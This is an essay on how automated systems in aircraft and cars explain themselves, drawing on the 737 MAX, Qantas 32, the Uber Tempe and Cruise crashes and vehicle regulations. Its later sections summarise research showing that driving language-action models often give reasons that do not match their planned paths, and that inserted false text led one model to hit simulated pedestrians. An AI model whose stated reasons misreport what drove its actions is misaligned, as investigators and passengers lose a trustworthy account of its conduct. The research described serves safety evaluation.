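An explanation that is wrong more often than the system it describes can make people less safe. Suppose a protection system acts on bad data once in 10 million hours, and a message saying "bad data: switch protection off" appears by mistake once in 100,000 hours. Even if the message also catches every real fault, a crew that always obeyed it would switch off a healthy system about 100 times for each time it switched off a faulty one. Always obeying would be sensible only if flying without protection were less than a hundredth as dangerous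 as flying with the fault.

Training crews to question the message solves only part of this problem. The FAA agreed with Cessna that pilots can follow procedures for ignoring erroneous information on a display, but only if they are fully aware of the conflict and understand it. A crew that sees an explanation contradict the aircraft's behaviour needs a third source to find out which is at fault.

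Explanations help engineers during development, which offsets some of the work of producing them. Clancey recalled that the MYCIN team used the program's explanations every day to refine its medical models. Engineers can use explanations this way without showing them to pilots or certifying them for the cockpit.

### The case for reliability first

These costs suggest that a manufacturer should spend first on redundant sensors, limited authority and simpler logic. An explanation prevents an accident only if a person notices it, understands it and acts in time with a working control. As an illustration, if pilots notice 90% of messages, understand 80% of those they notice and act correctly on 80% of those they understand, they will act correctly on about 58% of all messages. If only 1% of bad readings affect two sensors alike, a system that compares the sensors and blocks the action when they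 disagree would stop the other 99% of bad readings from causing it, without anyone reading a message.

Limiting the software's authority helps with the remaining 1%, because pilots can overpower a false command even if they do not understand it. Simpler logic has fewer states for engineers to test and for pilots to learn. Boeing's redesign of MCAS combined a sensor comparison with tight limits on what the software could do.

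Clancey's remark that an explanation module would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes supports part of this argument. But in addition to better components, he wanted designers to simulate people and machines together, as his group at NASA had done with pilots, controllers and TCAS. Such simulations could reveal a need for better information as easily as a need for another sensor.

The main reply is that every aircraft can enter states its designers did not foresee. Flight Safety Australia reported that the disc failure on Qantas 32 was the first of its kind in that engine family's 40-year, 200-million-hour history. One fragment cut wiring in the wing's leading edge, and another cut wiring under the fuselage that included backups for some of the same systems. The designers had routed the wires separately to prevent this, but the damage was greater than regulators had predicted in their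 guidance on engine bursts.

Redundancy still helped Qantas 32 a great deal, because enough of the aircraft survived for the crew to fly it. But after an unforeseen failure, somebody has to find out which parts still work, and the crew cannot learn this from reliability figures.

Prewritten explanations are of limited use in unforeseen situations, because engineers can write messages only about causes they foresee. The Qantas crew got more from displays of the aircraft's current state. Pilots of an A380 cannot see its control surfaces from the cockpit, so before landing the crew moved the controls and watched the flight control page to see what responded. The possibility of unforeseen situations is therefore a better argument for showing pilots the state of the aircraft than for giving them explanations.

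### Where one change does both jobs

Reliability and explanation compete when both need the same money, certification staff or space in front of the operator. A carmaker whose cars brake for obstacles that aren't there might have to choose between improving obstacle detection and displaying the objects the car detects. Better detection helps every driver, including those who never look at the display. The display helps with the remaining errors, but it takes some of the driver's attention on every journey. If false braking is frequent enough that drivers need the display, the carmaker should usually improve detection first.

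Software that compares two angle-of-attack vanes can disable a function when they disagree and use the same result to tell the crew "function off: vanes disagree". The sensors and the comparison are already there, so the message adds mainly wording, display space and tests. Pilots also need to know that the function is off, because the aircraft may now handle differently.

Announcing a failure can also make the hardware safer. In an illustrative case, an aircraft has two sensors, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails independently about once in 100,000 hours. If the first failure is silent and mechanics check for it only every 5,000 hours, the aircraft will fly with one working sensor for 2,500 hours on average. The second sensor will then fail before the first is repaired about five times in 10 million hours. If an alert gets the first sensor repaired within ten hours, this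 will happen about twice in a billion hours, or 250 times less often.

In this example the mechanic needs the explanation most. The second sensor is still working, so the pilots may not need to act. A maintenance message could get the repair done without adding to the cockpit alerts.

### Cheaper substitutes

Sometimes a simpler design removes the need for a message. Five settings that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, and removing two settings leaves eight. Some combinations may behave the same way, but operators still have fewer to learn and designers have fewer to label. Removing settings also makes the system less flexible, so a mode that pilots regularly use to reduce their workload may be worth keeping.

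Movement that the operator can feel can also substitute for explanation. The Boeing 777's control wheel, for example, pushes back at the bank limit. The operator learns something about the vehicle directly, without having to read. De Crespigny did this on Qantas 32 by rehearsing the landing at 4,000 feet, with the aircraft set up as it would be for the approach. Speed and stall warnings sounded a few minutes later, and he told Flight Safety Australia that they were unexpected but that he knew the aircraft would fly.

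Movement that the operator can feel also has limits as a signal. An autopilot can roll an aircraft too slowly for anyone to notice. Near Amsterdam, the thrust levers moved back to idle in plain view of the crew, but this didn't alert them because they expected reduced thrust. Movement works best as a signal when it is quick or resists something the operator is trying to do.

A single clear off switch may offer the most benefit for the time and complexity it adds, provided the person can still control the vehicle after using it. A switch that stopped MCAS but left the pilots' electric trim working would have let the Ethiopian captain finish correcting the stabilizer. The switch should be easy to find and work in every mode.

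A control also needs to show whether it has worked. On Qantas 32 the crew fired the first extinguisher into the damaged engine, got no confirmation and repeated the procedure, then did the same with the second bottle. After landing they switched off the outer left engine, whose shutdown wiring had been cut by debris, and all but one of the cockpit displays went blank. The first officer learned by radio from the fire commander outside that the engine was still running. Firefighters stopped it about three hours after landing by pumping foam into the intake.

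## What cars must tell drivers and passengers

Airline pilots train on a particular type of aircraft and go back to the simulator for regular checks. Most drivers pass one test, often decades before they own a car that can brake or steer by itself, and nobody checks whether they have read the manual. Drivers also have much less time than pilots to work out what a system is doing. A car at 110 km/h covers more than a kilometre in the 38 seconds that the Ethiopian crew probably took to reach the cutout switches.

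In a survey by Daniel McGehee of the University of Iowa, about 40% of American drivers reported surprises from driver assistance, according to a Slate extract in London Reconnections' *Autonomous surprises in Boeing 737 MAX & in cars*. One driver said an Infiniti suddenly slowed before a tight turn and nearly got her hit from behind. The 40% seems to include unexpected beeping as well as braking, so it only roughly indicates how often cars alarm their drivers.

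Software updates can also change a car between journeys. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to tell users what an update changes. Most drivers receive only this notice, not the retraining a pilot would get.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the pedestrian. Most of the classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

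| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
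| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, although its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing there.

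Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car gave her no signal that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

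If the SUV had braked fully without the delay, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph instead of 39. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. The police measured its full braking at 0.92 g, enough to stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. The 14 mph estimate allows 0.2 seconds for them to take hold.

An alert at that point would have come too late even for most attentive drivers. Earlier, the software had kept changing its classification of something near the car's path. It could have alerted the operator to this uncertainty, but on city streets such alerts might sound so often that she would learn to ignore them.

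The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators.

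The Volvo's factory-fitted systems might have done better, but Uber had switched them off to avoid interference between the radars. In Volvo's simulations, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not respond, the braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre's track tests also found that the car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

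Uber later removed the delay, kept the history of reclassified objects and left Volvo's systems on. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

### Rules for cars with a driver

Current rules distinguish cars whose driver must keep watching the road from cars that let the driver do something else. UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, including EU members, the UK and Japan, while the United States writes its own standards.

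| Rule | What the driver must be able to notice | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | System status, manoeuvres and prompts to pay attention | Throughout; before a manoeuvre the system starts; when attention lapses | Visual signals, with stronger warnings if the driver does not respond |
| FMVSS 127, US emergency braking | An imminent collision, or a malfunction | When the system detects either | Sound and a visual signal; a warning light for malfunctions |
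| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Status, failures, requests to take over and emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvres | Usually at least ten seconds before a minimum-risk stop | Visual signals, with sound or vibration for requests and stops |

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 and published on EUR-Lex, states that assistance systems support drivers but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for the car. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, escalate its warnings if they are not, and eventually stop if they remain unresponsive. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits in public materials and avoid exaggerating its abilities in their marketing.

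Under the original rules, a driver could start a lane change or confirm one that the car proposed. A 2025 amendment allowed the car to start one itself on a motorway if it notified the driver first. This gives the driver a chance to check the mirrors and stop the manoeuvre. The rule does not require the car to give a reason for the lane change, such as a slow lorry ahead.

As NHTSA originally issued it in May 2024, FMVSS 127 required automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians. The car must give the driver a visual and an audible warning of an imminent collision, but the warning does not have to identify the object. A warning light must come on if the system malfunctions or a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the standard. The light can therefore mean a dirty sensor that the driver could wipe clean or a computer fault that needs a mechanic. Telling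 the driver which problem it is would be cheap and immediately useful.

The standard's future is uncertain. NHTSA clarified the requirements for the warning signals in November 2024, then postponed those changes in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the litigation and a regulatory freeze had left them unsure whether and in what form the rule would take effect.

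### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It came into force in 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a request and switches off any entertainment on the car's own screens. The request must be visible and come with sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must intensify and, unless the car has stopped, include a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally a gentle stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

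For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. If it did not slow down during those ten seconds, it would have to issue the request more than half a kilometre ahead.

If a collision is imminent, the system has to act itself. In Tempe, Uber's software instead relied on the operator in the last second. Regulation 157 relies on drivers only for events the system can foresee, and gives them a usable amount of time to respond.

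Rules on takeover requests can work only if the system detects that it needs help. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of a perception failure that became a crash because the driver did not know about the danger.

### Braking that drivers cannot check

Uber's delay was meant to prevent phantom braking, which also happens in production cars. One cause is a faulty software update. In October 2021, Tesla released a test version of its driver-assistance software that triggered false collision warnings and sometimes emergency braking. The company traced this to a communication fault between two computer chips, which made the software miscalculate how fast objects were moving. It withdrew the update within hours, released a corrected version the next day and later recalled 11,704 cars.

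A driver who received one of those warnings could not identify the chip fault, and a message giving the object's speed would have repeated the error.

Drivers also find it hard to judge afterward whether an activation was justified. If the car brakes for a shadow, the outcome is the same as if it had avoided a real hazard, unless another car hits it from behind. A driver who was looking at the mirror when the braking began may honestly report that the road was empty when it was not. Honda's claim that some customers misunderstood its system could therefore be right in some cases, but drivers and dealers often have no record to check it against.

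The usual crash recorder does not help after a near miss. Under US rules, an event data recorder must save its data if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds or if an airbag deploys. Even braking at 1 g changes the speed by only 5.3 km/h in that time, so emergency braking without a collision does not meet the speed threshold. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to extend the recording of events before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, which will help investigators but not a driver who complains about a near miss.

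FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation. The car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking noticeably. A car could pass both tests and still brake for shadows on a motorway, because they check for known causes and don't measure how often false braking happens in normal use.

The Alliance told Congress in 2024 that the standard would make cars brake much earlier than drivers expected, causing rear-end collisions. The Alliance had a commercial interest in a weaker rule, but there is a real trade-off between braking early enough to prevent collisions and avoiding unnecessary braking. Measuring this trade-off requires data on cases where the system activated and no crash occurred, which manufacturers can often collect but regulators usually have to request.

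### Rules for vehicles without a driver

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185 and says it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes its purpose as setting common safety requirements and a shared way of checking them. Governments have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December 2026.

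The forum prepared a parallel global technical regulation, GTR 26, for countries such as the United States that do not use UN type approval. GTR 26 has no effect in a country until it is put into national law there. The US government's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026) asked for public comments on the draft. Regulators scheduled the first workshop on applying both texts for 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Workshops on ADS Implementation* (2026).

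Both texts give regulators a larger role than earlier rules did. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. It must explain why the design is acceptable. American law has required something similar for automatic aircraft systems since the 737 MAX crashes.

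Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data about the system's performance, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposed amendment to the global text, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, a recording of that length would have covered the moment when the software first detected the pedestrian.

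Passengers' needs differ from drivers' because an unexplained stop can frighten passengers even when they are safe. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) argue that people may perceive safe but unusual behaviour as dangerous if the vehicle does not communicate its intention. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles focus on what passengers can do in response. Passengers must be able to ask the vehicle to stop and, if the design relies on remote staff, to call those staff. Remote staff who can see the vehicle's surroundings through its cameras can probably explain a stop better than a prewritten message can.

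Police and firefighters need to give instructions as well as receive information. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* lists orders that officers might give by siren, light, sign or loudspeaker, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road. A manufacturer may use remote staff to comply, or may let the officer drive the vehicle. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires a voice link so emergency workers beside a driverless car can speak to a person responsible for it.

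### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the taxi. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a side collision. One of the taxi's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that she was underneath. A message giving the taxi's reason for moving would therefore have wrongly reported a side collision.

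The first video that reached Cruise's remote staff showed the impact but not the dragging. Staff soon obtained longer recordings, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, employees played the full video, or tried to, in several meetings without mentioning the dragging. They wanted the video to show it, but connection problems interrupted playback in some meetings. The law firm blamed poor leadership and judgement and found no deliberate plan to deceive. Cruise also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

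California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose information. Its first two written reports to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024.

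Regulators therefore needed a complete recording and a truthful account from the people who had watched it more than they needed an explanation from the vehicle. The recording eventually exposed both the software's mistake and the company's omission.

### What companies must report

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because a standing order issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deploys. They report less serious crashes monthly if there is enough property damage. The order also covers serious crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

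Companies that report a crash have to describe what happened before, during and after it. They do not have to report false braking that causes no crash, so regulators depend on complaints or special requests to find it. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, so the public may learn where the crash happened and what the damage was, but not what part the software played.

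Britain has adopted a broader duty in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes it a crime for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame. The government said in 2025 that it planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027, so the details of routine reporting still depend on further regulations.

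The UN rules add reporting from vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance with report templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". If those thresholds cover only collisions, a fleet could brake dangerously for months before anyone outside the company noticed.

### How the duties compare with aviation

Car rules match aircraft rules in some respects and fall well short in others:

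| Duty | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show the active mode | Required, including changes | Required for systems under Regulations 157 and 171 |
| Announce failures | Required if the crew needs to know | Required by Regulation 157; FMVSS 127 would require a warning light |
| Warn before handing back control | Recommended for problems that build up | Usually at least ten seconds under Regulation 157 |
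| Train the operator on the system | Required for airline pilots | Public information, but no training or test |
| Keep a record | Airliners record continuously | Mostly crashes and selected events |
| Give a reason for an action | Recommended when automatic thrust engages itself | Not required on the driver's display |

Car rules are arguably stricter than aircraft rules about handing back control. An autopilot can disconnect with little notice after a sudden fault, but a car under Regulation 157 normally has to keep driving for ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. The longer notice makes sense because the driver may be watching a film, while an airline pilot is supposed to be monitoring the flight.

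The biggest difference between pilots and drivers is training. The FAA can partly rely on pilots having practised with a system, but a car display has to work for someone who borrowed the car that morning. Familiar symbols and a few consistent sounds therefore suit cars better than detailed messages. The lack of training also makes differences between brands more dangerous, because the same chime may signal a different hazard in another car.

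Records are the other major gap. After Qantas flight 72 dived, investigators could examine data from before, during and after the dive, even though the aircraft had not crashed. The owner of a car that brakes on an empty road may have only their memory and perhaps dashcam footage. A short recording of every hard automatic braking event would help mechanics and regulators, but it would also raise questions about privacy and who can obtain the data.

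Regulation 157 requires a reason in one place, the car's event storage. When the system asks the driver to take over, the car must record the cause, using categories that include a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver and a system failure. The request on the driver's display must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, but explanatory text is optional. The picture is probably enough to get the driver's hands back on the wheel. But drivers would then steer better if they knew whether the car had reached the end of the motorway or lost a sensor, and part of that information is already in the car's event storage.

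## Explanations from systems that learn

Under UN Regulation 157, a car can store "system failure" as the cause of a takeover request because engineers wrote a rule for recognising such a failure. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data, so it has no such rules to report.

Boeing's engineers could have written the rules of MCAS on one page, and investigators could check each rule against the flight data. A neural network, the usual kind of learned system, multiplies its inputs by millions or billions of numbers called weights and combines the results in many layers. During training, software gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs resemble the examples, such as the paths human drivers took. No engineer chooses an individual weight, and no weight corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians". Someone with the weights can repeat the calculation and get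 the same braking command but still not know why the car braked.

Learning from data breaks the chain from requirement to code to test that conventional aircraft software relies on. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training. For example, if most training videos with a dark patch on the road also showed a car braking, a network might learn to brake for shadows, and no design document would mention it.

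### Looking for the cause afterwards

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional distinction between interpretable models, which people can understand directly, and models so complex that people need a second method to explain them. Engineers have several such methods for explaining why a car braked unexpectedly.

Explanation methods can highlight the inputs that contributed most to a network's output, for instance by colouring parts of the camera picture. SHAP, a common method, removes inputs in different combinations and averages how much difference each one makes. Suppose a network's braking score is 0 with no sensors, 0.2 with the camera alone, 0.4 with the radar alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the camera raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after the radar, so its share is the average, 0.35.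 The radar's share, calculated the same way, is 0.55, and the two shares add up to the full score of 0.9.

To test a highlight, engineers can blank out the coloured patch, then try other patches of the same size instead. If the highlight is correct, braking should weaken most when the coloured patch is missing. Engineers can also scramble the network's weights, which should change the highlights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that some popular methods produced nearly the same highlights as before, as if they were only tracing edges in the photograph. Even a correct highlight shows only where the network was sensitive. If a shadow is highlighted, the network may have misclassified the shadow as a car, or it may brake for anything dark.

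Engineers can also fit a simpler model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to the network's outputs. They have to check how well the rules match the network on new cases, especially the rare ones that matter. If a car brakes hard in 1% of video frames, a rule that it never brakes hard will match the network in 99% of them. The rules can also match for the wrong reason. "Brake for red lights ahead" might fit a network that actually responds to the shape of stopped cars, since most stopped cars have their brake lights on. Engineers could test for this by showing the network stopped cars with their lights off.

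A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome, as in "the car would not have braked if the van had been absent". Engineers can test it by removing the van from the video and running the network again, but removing it convincingly is difficult. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate the results of three removal tools and chose the one that was best at erasing shadows and reflections along with the object. They still had to discard some scenes, such as those where a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its taillights remained.

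Counterfactuals can mislead when an action has two sufficient causes. If a red light and a pedestrian would each make the car stop, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a careless tester might conclude that neither mattered. The tester also has to remove both together.

### Reasons in words

Some newer driving models produce explanations without a separate method. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a reason such as "slow down because the light ahead is red", and produces a path for the car to follow. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available model with about 10 billion weights, does this for the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

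The reason usually doesn't come from the driver, though it may read like a driver's own account. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues point out that in most datasets of driving explanations, observers wrote the text afterwards or software generated it from sensor data. A model trained on such text learns what sounds plausible to someone watching the car, which may differ from what caused the steering in the recording.

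The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some models produce the driving path and the written explanation from the same visual features, without using the explanation to choose the path. One reason is that writing out long explanations is too slow for real-time driving.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. One test, suggested by the paper's strictest definition of faithfulness, is to overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's text. If the model is faithful, the car should turn right even though the camera images have not changed.

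### How often the words match the driving

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 reasons, each with a planned path, from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the reasons unreliable, mostly because they described the scene wrongly, for example by placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the planned path. The model therefore gave a reliable reason and planned a path that matched it in only 74 of the 150 cases, about half.

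The model would probably score better on ordinary driving, since the researchers chose scenes for variety. Its reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, where it had to identify the lanes and determine whether there was a gap.

A mismatch could be a useful warning even if nobody knows its cause. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that uses another AI model to compare the reason with the path. It worked better when they also gave it the path's position relative to the lanes, because a car following a bend can otherwise seem to be changing lanes. The monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also gave many false alarms. The researchers had already removed the unreliable reasons by hand, which isn't possible while a car is driving.

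Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check on four models. When a model wrote that it would go left or right, they looked at where its path ended. They also edited the text while keeping the pictures the same, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to allow for models that react to any change of wording. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

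| Model | Stated left or right matched the path | Shift when the text gave a wrong decision | Shift when the text was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| ORION | Too few cases | None | 7% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | Under 1% |

ORION's results come from a different set of scenes. AutoVLA also ran on that set, where it matched in 187 of 202 cases.

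By this count, the two Alpamayo models did no better than chance at predicting their own direction. The true agreement may be higher, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading. Yu's team measured paths against the lane because of this problem. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, so many of its statements probably concerned full turns, which are easier to score.

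### A matching reason can still be the wrong one

The models rank differently in the last two columns of the table than in the first. AutoVLA's words matched its driving best, but deleting them had more effect than changing their meaning. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended more on the meaning, although its stated directions matched worst.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber found the same pattern in a simulator. In *VLADriveBench*, they compared what models wrote about speeding up or slowing down with what the models did. ORION's words matched its actions in at least 74% of cases in every situation, whereas the Alpamayo models sometimes fell below 50%. The researchers then inserted text that ORION had written before braking throughout another drive, which shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the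 single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85. The text influenced the car, but its meaning had little effect. ORION's reasons and actions matched because both were responses to the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. When the road was empty and the researchers inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, the model drove 20 metres less than usual in six seconds. They also placed obstacles in the simulated road and kept inserting the claim that the road was clear. The car, which had always stopped without this text, hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. NVIDIA had trained the model on real-world video, so the simulated images may have made it rely on text more than it would on a real road.

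A faithful explanation can be a safety problem. If the explanation controls the car, a false sentence can cause a crash. If it doesn't, false sentences can't affect the driving, but passengers and investigators cannot rely on the explanation even when it sounds true. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that neither design provides both protection from false sentences and reliable reasons for the car's actions. A manufacturer could still choose the second design if it labelled the text as commentary and kept it out of accident reports.

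Deleting all of Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly changed its path in Manalu's experiment. The images alone may usually lead to the same path, so that the text matters mainly when it is wrong. On an ordinary drive, the explanation "I slowed because of the pedestrian" could then be true even if generating that sentence had no effect on what the car did.

A model can learn to drive better without giving better reasons for its actions. NVIDIA improved its Alpamayo models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Foutter's team had a person compare 200 outputs from before and after this training, and found that the paths had often improved while the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. *RFEval* (2026), which studied language models in general, found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. Training may also strengthen the connection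 between a model's reasons and its driving. Nguyen's team suspected this had happened with Alpamayo 1.5, which followed its text more closely than the earlier version did.

Foutter and colleagues tried to reward faithfulness directly, using a second model to check whether the description, the justification and the path agree. Their model's consistency score was 4% higher than with the best existing training method and 18% higher than with training for accurate paths alone. The model also responded better when they altered scenes to include rare events. They accept that a model could pass every check and still choose its path through a process its text does not describe.

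### Understandable by design or proven by results

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop trying to explain black box models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the assumption that understandable models are less accurate. She found that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or an aircraft's speed.

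The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Many treatments based on plausible theories, meanwhile, have harmed patients. London would therefore choose a more accurate system over a more understandable one, if people had tested it for the specific task and used it only for that task.

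Driving research partly supports Rudin. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that a simple rule-based planner, which followed the centre of the lane and adjusted its speed to traffic, beat the learned planners of the time in simulated driving. But the simulator gave it a map and the positions of other road users. A real car has to find these in camera images, and nobody has written rules that do this as well as learned systems. Later learned planners also caught up with the rule-based one.

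An example from aviation suggests that engineers can sometimes prove a network is safe without explaining it. Researchers replaced the large tables in a drone collision-avoidance system related to ACAS X with small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a mathematical solver to check whether the networks' advice followed certain rules. They proved that some rules held for every input within a stated range, but in other cases the solver ran out of time. Each network had only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. A camera image has millions of inputs, and nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of pixel values.

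The best approach for vehicles may be for a learned system to detect objects and for understandable rules to decide how to respond. Engineers could then inspect the list of objects passed between the two. This would not explain detection errors, but it would show whether a car braked because it detected something or because it decided badly. Yu and colleagues describe the industry as moving instead towards single models that turn images directly into paths. That may improve the driving, but it leaves engineers without a list of objects to inspect.

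London's comparison with medicine also has a weakness. Carmakers keep updating their software, and each retrained model is in effect a new drug, whereas aspirin stays the same after its trials.

### Europe's proposal for aviation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI in general and does not yet specify requirements for pilots, aircraft design or air traffic control. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* adds that the second proposal would apply the general framework to each field's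 rules.

EASA's AI roadmap, which preceded the proposal, sorts systems by their relationship to the people using them:

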